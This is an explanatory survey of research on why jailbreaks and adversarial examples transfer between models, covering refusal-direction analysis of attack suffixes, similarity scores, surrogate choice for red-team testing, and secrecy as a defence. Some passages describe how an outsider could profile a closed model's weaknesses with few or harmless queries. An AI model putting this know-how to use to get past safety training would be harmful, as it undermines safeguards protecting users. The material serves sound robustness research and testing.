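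*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives an idea of how much agreement is of this general kind. It compares how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts gets past refusal in different models. The table gives the average correlation between two models, corrected for sampling noise. It also takes the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model and gives their success rate on the second as a fraction of their success rate on the first.

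| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative success of the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Prompts that were strong on one model kept about 92% of their success on a model pretrained separately on different data, so a prompt's strength alone can account for much of its transfer. But all the models had the same architecture and nearly all had the same safety training, so the figure would probably be lower between two companies' models.

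How closely two models are related matters more for particular combinations of jailbreak and request. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, the researchers estimated how strong each jailbreak template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtracted both. The correlation between models from the same run then exceeded the correlation between models from separate runs on the same data by 0.525, up from 0.210. A tester can therefore learn a good deal about which templates are generally dangerous from a model only distantly related to the target, but needs a much more closely related model to predict whether a particular template will work for a particular request.

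### Evidence that similarity causes transfer

Models from the same family tend to have higher similarity scores, but they also often share training data or learn from one another's outputs, so the correlation could come from shared training rather than from similarity itself. To test this, Angell and colleagues tried to increase the similarity of three pairs of models from different families. They trained each surrogate further to answer harmless requests more like its target. The similarity score rose in all three pairs, by at most 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59).

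Transfer increased too, on two kinds of test. In one, Angell and colleagues took a fixed set of jailbreaks, selected those that were strong on the surrogate, and averaged their scores on the target. They did this before and after the training, and the average rose for all three pairs. Neither the target nor the jailbreaks had changed, so the average rose because the training changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the surrogate.

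In an example from Angell's talk, a well-known role-play jailbreak was very strong on the surrogate, a Qwen model, but weak on the target, a Llama model. After the training, the Qwen model refused it too, so the jailbreak no longer counted as strong and no longer pulled down the average. The surrogate now predicted the target's behavior better, but that is not quite what most people mean by increased transfer.

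In the other test, the researchers built new attacks on each surrogate before and after the training. Attacks built on the altered surrogates worked better on the targets in every comparison. This is the better evidence that similarity causes transfer, because the attacks themselves had changed. The gain was marginal for the smallest models and considerably larger for the biggest pair, a 14-billion-parameter surrogate and a 27-billion-parameter target.

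It is less certain that the nearest-neighbour score measures the kind of similarity that helps attacks transfer. The training also made the surrogate's answers more like the target's, and any of these changes could have helped the attacks. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

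### What suffixes change inside a model

A listener at the talk suggested that the prediction should fail when a model is compared with itself before and after refusal training. The two versions should represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the later one refuses harmful requests. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a case, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test of the hypothesis, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence.

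*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025) studies refusal directly. The researchers built 100 attack strings, or suffixes, for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations on each of four open models. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within one model, though a smaller test covers transfer between two models.

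The analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier work had identified. Average a model's internal numbers over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to the model's internal numbers makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Let $a_p$ be the internal numbers for request $p$ alone and $a_{p+q}$ those for the request with suffix $q$. The study examines four features:

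- refusal alignment, $a_p \cdot v$, which is how far the request alone points in the refusal direction
- suffix push, $a_p \cdot v - a_{p+q} \cdot v$, which is how far the suffix moves the request away from refusal
- sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the internal numbers at right angles to $v$
- similarity in meaning between the new request and the one for which the suffix was built

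Similarity in meaning accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success. The researchers put the other three features into one regression for each model. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when one feature increases by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal alignment | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
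| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal alignment matters more. If a suffix with average push has a 1% chance of success, one standard deviation more push would raise that chance to about 27% on Llama 2 but only to about 3% on Llama 3.2. The sideways shift has a small effect, which is positive on two models and negative on the other two. Together, the three features and their interactions account for 50% to 69% of the variation on three models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

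The researchers also tested whether these relationships were causal. When they changed the search to favour suffixes with more push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% at the two highest. Rewording requests so that they pointed less towards refusal also helped, but the correlations were weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. These effects are in the expected direction but much smaller than one might expect from the regression.

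To test transfer between models, they tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and the reverse. Llama 3.2's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, suffixes with more push again tended to succeed more. In the opposite direction no feature was significant, probably because so few suffixes worked. A similarity score that is the same in both directions cannot predict this difference, and the averaged AUROC of Angell and colleagues would not show it.

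Both studies trace transfer to what happens inside the model, but they differ on how much refusal training has to do with it. Angell and colleagues deliberately measured similarity on prompts unrelated to refusal, and they conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw more basic than imperfect safety training. In the suffix study, the two most useful features are both defined by the refusal direction. The findings could be compatible, since two models that represent text similarly may also separate harmful from harmless prompts similarly, in which case a suffix that pushes one away from refusal would also push the other away. Testing this would require both measurements on the same pairs of models, and the suffix study covers only one pair. Its weak result for similarity in meaning is not evidence against Angell and colleagues, because that result concerns the similarity of two requests rather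 than two models.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, give the attack itself more weight in explaining transfer. They removed parts of an input one at a time and measured how much each affected the model's judgement of the user's intent. In their example, a suffix built on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model but only 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version, which refused the request. Swapping the two halves of the suffix lowered its share on the original model to 40%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the search used to build the suffix overfits the surrogate. This is one example, but it fits the earlier finding by Meade and colleagues that such strings failed to transfer between the same two models. Two models from one family can apparently be too different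 for an overfitted attack to transfer, even if ordinary persona jailbreaks would work on both.

### Which similarity to measure

The rotated network described earlier shows that one similarity score cannot predict transfer for every kind of attack. Rotating a network's internal numbers leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so the original and rotated networks have a nearest-neighbour score of exactly 1. That score correctly predicts that attacks on the input will transfer, but attacks on the internal numbers hardly transfer despite it.

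For attacks on internal numbers, Gupta and colleagues needed a score that detects rotation, so they used the average cosine between two models' internal numbers for the same text. Among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, all fine-tuned from the same starting point, the cosine was above 0.9 for every pair, and these attacks transferred consistently. Among models that different developers had trained independently, it was below 0.05, and the attacks mostly failed. Another common score, centred kernel alignment, was as high as 0.99 for some independent pairs, so a tester who relied on it could have expected transfer where there was almost none. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, calls the geometric alignment measured by the cosine "the deciding mechanism".

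Similarity also depends on the layer at which it is measured. Gupta and colleagues compared vision-language models just after the connector and found no pair with similar representations. At the last layer, models built on the same language model were again highly similar. These models would seem like good candidates for transfer if compared only at the last layer, but image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues describe their scores as heuristics that nobody has shown to be sufficient for predicting transfer.

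### Similarity to a closed model

Computing the nearest-neighbour score requires the internal numbers of both models, so only the developer of a closed model can compare it with any public model.

Even the developer may learn little from the score. All 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested were open, and pairs from different families were generally less similar. A closed model and a public surrogate usually come from different families, so most of their scores would probably fall in the range where transfer was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. A high score would be a clear warning that jailbreaks for the public model are likely to work on the developer's model too, but a low score would not rule this out. The score also doesn't account for any filter around the model.

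An outsider might instead measure similarity from replies. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did this for 82 models from 24 providers, including closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the same prompts to every model and used a separate public model to turn each reply into a list of numbers. If $\mu_{ij}$ is the average list for model $i$'s replies to prompt $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $i'$ over $m$ prompts is

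$$D_{ii'} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \mu_{ij} - \mu_{i'j} \rVert^2}$$

Models that gave similar replies tended to be similarly vulnerable. Helm and colleagues used this pattern to predict which models were in the most vulnerable quarter, based on their replies to 50 of the 2,622 prompts (about 2%). They scored the predictions by average precision, where random guessing would get about 0.25. Predictions based only on the distance between models' replies scored 0.87. Adding the share of the 50 prompts that had worked as jailbreaks raised the score to 0.94, but with that many prompts, the share carried 84% of the weight in the combined prediction. Distance was most useful with five prompts or fewer, too few to measure the share reliably.

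Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which is useful to an outsider who does not want to attract the provider's attention. This result agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that harmless text contains information about jailbreaks. Helm and colleagues also protected models with defences optimised on other models. Choosing the defence from the model with the most similar replies worked 4.1% better than choosing one from a model by the same provider.

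These results concern how vulnerable a model is overall and which defence suits it. They do not show whether a jailbreak built on one model will work on another. Two models can each be vulnerable to 20% of jailbreaks without having any of those jailbreaks in common. Helm and colleagues also counted a block by the provider as a refusal, so two services with quite different models could look alike because their filters are similar.

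Among the 150 language models described earlier, the prompts that broke a model identified its pretraining run. Using the success rates of 3,211 jailbreak prompts, the researchers could always match a model with another from the same run, out of 75 runs, even though the two had gone through safety training separately. With 50 random prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. Models from one run break on nearly the same prompts, so an outsider who found such a match for a closed model could predict its weaknesses well.

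This method uses jailbreaks instead of harmless prompts. At 20 replies per prompt, as in the study, 50 prompts would take 1,000 queries, which a provider has good reason to notice. The method also needs a public model from the same pretraining run as the target. It might therefore work on services that companies build on public models, but if a company pretrained its own model and never released it, there is usually no such public model. In the study, when two models came from separate runs on the same data, the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs.

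## Testing a model against a chosen set of surrogates

Unlike outsiders, developers can run attacks on their own model and count how many work, so they don't need to predict the success rate from similarity scores. But they cannot try every surrogate, because an attacker may use any public model or train a private one. A developer who can test with only five surrogates has to decide which five to use and how to combine the five success rates into one estimate of the risk.

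### The average rate and the oracle rate

Suppose a tester builds attacks on each surrogate in a set $S$ and tries them all on target $t$. The average rate is the mean of the separate success rates:

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{ASR}_{s \to t}$$

The oracle rate is the share of inputs on which at least one of the attacks succeeds. As before, $C_t$ is the set of inputs that the target gets right before the attack:

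$$\text{oracle rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } C_t \text{ on which an attack from some } s \in S \text{ succeeds}}{\text{number of inputs in } C_t}$$

Suppose the attacks made on each of three surrogates fool the target on 20 of 100 images. If each surrogate's attacks succeed on a different 20, the oracle rate is 60%. If they all succeed on the same 20, it is 20%. If their successes are independent, it is $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$. The average rate is 20% in all three cases, so it doesn't measure the overlap.

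An attacker who has one attempt and picks a surrogate at random will succeed 20% of the time. With three attempts on each image, the attacker may succeed up to 60% of the time, but only if they can tell which attempt worked and the failures have no consequences. Someone who sends malware can often tell when a copy has got through, but a person who posts an altered photograph for strangers to show to their chatbots may never find out. If a service bans an account after one failed attack, the attacker's success rate is again 20%. The oracle rate is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve with these attacks.

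An attacker may be able to exceed the oracle rate. Another surrogate might fool the target on some of the remaining 40 images, and an attacker can also build a single attack on several surrogates. The attack by Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded 76.8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 when they built it on three CLIP models together, but only 23.0% of the time when they used one. If neither of the other two did better alone, three separate attacks would have an oracle rate of at most 69%, less than the combined attack's success rate.

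The average rate also depends heavily on which surrogates the tester includes. Adding seven useless surrogates to the three in the example would lower the average from 20% to 6%, although the target would be no safer. The oracle rate would stay at 60%, since adding a surrogate can never lower it. This is how the deepfake detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* could have average rates of 7% and 20% but an oracle rate of 96%. But when the target is a chatbot, the oracle rate magnifies a judge's mistakes, as taking the best of ten replies does.

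### Choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a way to choose the surrogates. It is for companies that must show regulators how vulnerable their models are, for instance under the EU's AI Act.

Cox and Bunzel begin by arguing that no company can test for every transferable attack. The altered inputs that fool a model form large connected regions rather than scattered points, and an attack transfers where the surrogate's region overlaps the target's. Full coverage would mean finding every overlap with every possible surrogate. Earlier research they cite found that transferable changes can span about 25 dimensions. Trying just ten values in each dimension would take $10^{25}$ tests for a single image. They also cite a proof that a related problem is computationally hard, but that problem concerns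 outliers in training data, so the proof adds little to their case.

Since nobody can map the overlaps directly, Cox and Bunzel use similarity as a stand-in, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, the calculation works as follows:

1. Give both models the same $n$ inputs and record the internal numbers at a chosen layer of each.
2. For each model, make an $n \times n$ table that gives the similarity of its internal numbers for every pair of inputs.
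3. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

If $K$ and $L$ are the centred tables, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example in which each model represents a picture by a single number.

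| Picture | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Black dog | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| White van | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Black van | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Model A separates dogs from vans and model B separates white from black, so their score is 0. Model C does both but separates dogs from vans more strongly, so its score is 0.8 with A and 0.2 with B. Each model here produces one number per picture, so the score is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. Real models have many layers and produce thousands of numbers per layer, so a tester also has to combine the scores of many pairs of layers.

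Cox and Bunzel then recommend these steps:

1. Compute the CKA score between the unreleased model and each candidate surrogate.
2. Put candidates that score at least about 0.55 in a similar group, and those that score at most about 0.35 in a dissimilar group.
3. Choose more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group.
4. Build attacks on each and try them on the model.
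5. Use regression to estimate the risk from the results.

Similar surrogates belong in the test because their weak regions probably overlap most with the target's. Attacks made on dissimilar surrogates should transfer less often, but they may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss. In terms of the earlier example, Cox and Bunzel want surrogates whose attacks fool the target on different images, so that a few surrogates come close to the oracle rate of a much larger set.

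### How far the proposal can be trusted

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared public convolutional networks that classify images, so the thresholds come from one kind of model. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the two thresholds two standard deviations above and below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one pair in 44 would count as similar and one in 44 as dissimilar. Some developers would find no surrogate for one of the groups. The DenseNet family, for example, scored low with every other design, so the developer of such an unusual network might have no similar surrogate outside that network's family.

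With other models, the thresholds could fail in the opposite way. Gupta and colleagues found CKA scores as high as 0.99 between independently trained models, and a developer who saw many such scores would put every candidate in the similar group. Cox and Bunzel do say that testers should run initial experiments to adjust the thresholds to their own field.

They also rely on Klause and Bunzel for the claim that CKA helps estimate how often attacks succeed. The evidence for this is mixed. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree to predict the success rates of transferred attacks, and report over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel call for more research before generalising the results to other attacks and networks.

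Cox and Bunzel outline a framework but do not test it. They give no regression formula and do not report using the framework on any model, so nobody knows whether five surrogates chosen by CKA would expose more weaknesses than five chosen at random. They say that five or more surrogates would give "greater statistical significance". Adding surrogates may expose more weaknesses, but it cannot yield a confidence interval for the risk from surrogates in general, because these are picked for their extreme scores and are not a random sample of what attackers use.

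The selection rule also has a gap, because its thresholds cover only each surrogate's similarity to the target, while the oracle rate depends on how much the surrogates' successes overlap. If two surrogates were both very different from the target but nearly identical to each other, the second would add almost nothing. A tester could avoid this by also computing the scores between surrogates, which requires no new measurements of their internal numbers.

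### Surrogates that resist attacks themselves

A tester can also choose the surrogates that exposed the most weaknesses in past tests. Much of the evidence concerns robust surrogates, which are models trained to withstand attacks, usually by adversarial training. Three studies found that a robust surrogate is the better choice when the target is also robust, but their results differ for ordinary targets.

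Awad and colleagues took the four robust surrogates in their test from a set of 36 image classifiers that they had adversarially trained. On average, attacks made with these surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 percentage points more than attacks made with ordinary surrogates did. For ordinary targets, the difference was only 6 points.

The results for individual pairs are more useful to a tester. Against every robust target, each of the four robust surrogates did more damage than any of the ordinary ones. One robust surrogate, an EfficientNet-B0, was the most damaging of all eight for ten of the sixteen targets and came within ten points of the most damaging for the other six. It would have been a good choice for a tester with time for only one surrogate, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

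Ordinary surrogates did better than robust ones against ordinary targets of closely related design. Awad and colleagues name three pairs in which the surrogate and target are a small and a large version of one design. In all three, the ordinary surrogate lowered the ordinary target's accuracy by 3.5 to 8.6 points more than the robust surrogate did. A developer whose model resembles a popular public one should therefore include the ordinary version of that public model in the test.

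Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found a much larger advantage for ordinary surrogates. They attacked defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers that resist attacks, and changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. For most attacks, the surrogates were an ordinary and a robust version of the same network, WideResNet-101-2. The table shows average success rates across the nine attacks that send no queries to the target.

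| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 54.4% | 20.9% |
| Defended ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| Defended ConvNeXt-L | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Defended Swin-L | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| Mix of a defended and an ordinary model | 2.1% | 6.0% |

A developer who tested the defended Swin-L only with the ordinary surrogate would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about nine. The 2025 comparison in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security* also found that, on average, undefended surrogates understate the risk to defended targets.

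The choice of surrogate can reverse a comparison between two defences. The mixed model in the last row combines the outputs of a defended network and an ordinary one. It looks nearly three times as vulnerable as Swin-L to attacks made with the ordinary surrogate, presumably because they fool its ordinary network, but slightly less vulnerable than Swin-L to attacks made with the robust surrogate.

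One of the nine attacks, LGV, happens to test whether the surrogate's robustness is what matters, because it begins by training the surrogate further at a high learning rate. Djilani and colleagues found that this destroyed the surrogate's robustness, leaving it with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while copies that another attack had altered only slightly still averaged about 52%. LGV then behaved like an attack built on an ordinary model. It fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 81.3% of the time, while the other eight attacks, built on the same robust network, averaged 13.3%. On the defended Swin-L, LGV succeeded only 1.6% of the time, against an average of 7.4% for the others.

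### Why the studies disagree about ordinary targets

Awad and colleagues let the attacker change the image by up to 16, four times as much as Djilani and colleagues did. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the studies, because a robust surrogate is hard to fool with small changes, and an attack that barely works on the surrogate is unlikely to transfer.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested both limits using four robust classifiers and PGD, the standard attack. PGD fooled the robust classifiers it was built on 14% to 42% of the time with changes of up to 4, and 63% to 95% of the time with changes of up to 16.

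The same researchers also tested LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with the ordinary CLIP vision encoder and with three robust versions of it. They kept the language model and the connector fixed, and counted an attack as successful if it made the system give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly before the attack.

| Attack built on | Attack used on | Changes up to 4 | Changes up to 16 |
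|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | Same encoder | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary encoder | Robust encoders | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Robust encoders | Ordinary encoder | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| Robust encoders | Other robust encoders | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |

The third row supports the explanation based on size. With the same surrogates and target, raising the limit increased the success rate from almost zero to nearly a third. The second row is a warning to chatbot developers, because most of the 2026 attacks on closed chatbots used ordinary CLIP models as surrogates. A developer who switched to a robust encoder and repeated those tests might see success rates below 1%, even though an attacker using another robust encoder as the surrogate could succeed far more often.

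The surrogates were also trained to different levels of robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to withstand changes of up to 2, which made them only mildly robust. With changes of up to 4, PGD reduced the accuracy of the four surrogates to between 7% and 14%. In the other study, slightly altered copies of the robust surrogate still classified about half of all images correctly under AutoAttack, a harsher test. Djilani and colleagues describe their work as a study of extremely robust models that complements earlier work on mildly robust ones. Mild training might help attacks made on a surrogate work on many other models, without making the surrogate itself too hard to attack.

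Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of targets. Djilani and colleagues used a single ordinary target, ResNet-50, and their main surrogate was a wider and deeper relative of it. Awad and colleagues also found that ordinary surrogates did better when the target was closely related to them. But that advantage was less than 9 points of accuracy, so a close relationship between surrogate and target is unlikely to explain, on its own, a gap of more than 30 points in the success rate.

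The size of the change has the most direct support of these explanations, but it is not established. No study here compares matched ordinary and robust surrogates at both limits on the same ordinary targets. The closest comparison is by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who tested classifiers. At a limit of 16, PGD fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average when built on a robust Swin-B, and 6.2% when built on an ordinary ResNet-50. But the two surrogates differ in architecture as well as robustness. Ordinary surrogates can also do much better than 6.2% with a better attack, since OPS, a method designed for transfer, reached 95.5% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B.

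### Shared weakness or general damage

The researchers interpret even matching results differently. Awad and colleagues attribute transfer to features that models share, such as an animal's shape. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that with changes as large as 16, many attacks simply damage the picture enough to confuse most models, so they use changes of up to 4 as the main test of whether two models share a weakness.

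At that limit, they still found transfer between robust classifiers. A robust ResNet-50 gave a wrong label for 0.4% of images altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, but for about 7% of those altered to fool each of three robust classifiers with other architectures. Similar training helped transfer much more than a shared architecture did. Plain PGD transferred between the robust classifiers about as well as OPS did (5.8% and 5.9% on average), which suggests that the transfer came from something the models share and not from a clever attack.

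To look for that shared property, the researchers compared which parts of an image each model is sensitive to. For every colour value, they recorded 1 if raising it noticeably increased the model's loss, −1 if lowering it did, and 0 if the loss hardly changed either way. The cosine between two models' maps was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier and positive for pairs of robust classifiers. Djilani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they measured gradient alignment, the quantity $R$ in the older theory, on 1,000 images.

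A developer may care less about why an attack works than about how much it is allowed to change the image. If real attackers can change an image by 16 and people would still recognise it, a wrong answer is a failure whether the attack exploited a shared weakness or damaged the picture. The cause matters more when choosing surrogates, because general damage should show up with many of them, while a tester who uses the wrong kind can miss a shared weakness entirely.

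### Surrogates for systems that clean their inputs

Some systems run each image through a purifier, which is meant to remove any attack before the image reaches the classifier. A purifier may blur the image, compress it, or use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs a clean picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, using attacks that changed no colour value by more than 4. Attacks designed without taking the purifier into account succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time.

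The researchers then built attacks through a surrogate purifier. The table gives success rates on four of the eight targets for two surrogates.

| Target purifier | Surrogate: simple blur | Surrogate: small diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur with noise | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 8.8% | 58.0% |

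DiffPure appears to stop more than nine attacks in ten when tested with the blur as the surrogate, but with the diffusion surrogate it stops about one in three. The researchers suggest choosing a surrogate that leaves only a few parts of the image sensitive. An attack that survives a strong purifier tends to survive weaker ones too, whereas an attack built through a weak purifier can rely on many small changes that a stronger one will remove. The researchers compared only three surrogate purifiers, so this is a plausible rule of thumb, not a tested criterion.

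These rates probably overstate the danger to a closed system. Every attack was built with full access to the target's ResNet-50 classifier, and only the purifier differed between surrogate and target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, since attacks built with the blur as the surrogate's purifier mostly failed on diffusion purifiers. That shows the purifier matters, but not how many attacks would succeed if the classifier were secret too. The developer can find out by repeating the test with a surrogate that uses a different classifier behind the purifier.

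## How much protection secrecy gives

Keeping the classifier secret would make such an attack harder, but how much harder is a matter for measurement. Companies that offer closed models withhold weights, architecture and training data alike, and Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, report that AI companies have begun to justify this on security grounds. That justification mixes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

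- Secrecy lowers the success of some attacks.
- Secrecy is enough to make a system secure.
- Secrecy is worth what it costs in outside scrutiny.

Even if secrecy lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 35%, the attack still works about one time in three. A company that hides its model's design and training from attackers may also deter honest researchers, who would have reported a weakness before a criminal used it.

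### Whether weights are a key or a design

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that an army should be able to lose its cipher system to the enemy without harm. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily change, has to stay secret. Designers must assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it.

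Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a design can help, since attackers must first work out how the system functions. But they object to relying on secrecy because it is risky and can give a false sense of security.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small secret, which should normally be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to learn anything about by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers added to a model's output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual output. A new random choice for each input can qualify, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

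An attacker who has a model's weights can do far more than one who knows only its design. Attacks on Magika, the file-type classifier in Gmail, worked about 90% of the time when built with the target's weights but only 35% of the time when built with those of a retrained copy. Similarly, AutoAttack almost always fooled the deepfake detectors whose weights it used, but its success rate fell to between 21% and 32% on other detectors with the same backbone.

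Model weights are worth keeping secret, but they are a much weaker secret than a cipher key because they are harder to replace and attackers don't need an exact copy. Replacing them means training a new model, which is feasible for a small file classifier but very expensive for a large chatbot. Even then, many old attacks keep working, as the 35% success rate on retrained copies of Magika shows, whereas a new cipher key makes a stolen one useless for future messages. Queries also reveal a lot about a model. Papernot and colleagues imitated Amazon's classifier well enough to attack it without recovering its weights. An attack built on a roughly similar model may well work, while an almost correct key to a good cipher decrypts nothing.

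Hall and colleagues point out another difficulty with the comparison. Engineers can usually separate an ordinary software system's design from the private data it handles, but an AI model's design is hard to separate from its training data because that data shapes how the model behaves.

### Defended and undefended models

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum study what an attacker gains by knowing whether the target's developer has defended it against adversarial inputs. They tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the models classify ImageNet photographs, and others sort the small CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. The defended models came from the RobustBench leaderboard. The attacks were designed to cause any wrong label and could change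 a colour value by at most 4 out of 255 on ImageNet and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over all nine. For each dataset, the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
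|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Defended | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |

Attacks did better on average when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. But two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used undefended surrogates.

Attacks built on undefended surrogates understate the risk to defended models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. Fenaux and colleagues report a factor of 2.15 for ImageNet.

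They also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates. Across ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between robustness and transfer stayed between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. They concluded that robustness is not an important factor, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

### Solving one game

Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of models as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate to maximize the target's errors, while the defender picks a defended or an undefended target to minimize them. Neither sees the other's choice. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the target gets wrong under an attack called VNI-FGSM, including those it would get wrong without the attack.

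| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Neither side can safely settle on one option. If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate and get 36.41. The defender could then lower that to 34.84 by switching to an undefended model. But the attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate and get 58.16, and the defender would have to switch back. Each side does best to choose at random, with probabilities that the other cannot exploit.

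Let $q$ be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The attacker can then expect

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) \quad \text{with an undefended surrogate}$$

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) \quad \text{with a defended surrogate}$$

The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender wants the larger one to be as small as possible. As $q$ increases, the undefended surrogate becomes more profitable and the defended one less so. The best $q$ is therefore the one that makes them equal:

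$$23.32q = 6.40(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{6.40}{29.72} \approx 0.2153$$

The defender should use an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Whichever surrogate the attacker picks, the expected error rate is then

$$34.84 \times 0.2153 + 36.41 \times 0.7847 \approx 36.07$$

This is the value of the game. The same reasoning applied to the attacker shows that they should use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time.

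If the defender must reveal its model before the attacker moves, the attacker will match it. An undefended model then leads to 58.16 and a defended one to 36.41. The defender chooses the defended model, and disclosure leaves it $36.41 - 36.07 = 0.34$ points worse off.

### What such small costs can support

Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In the other seven, the defender's best plan was to use the same kind of model every time, so secrecy made no difference. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, as a real attacker would, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

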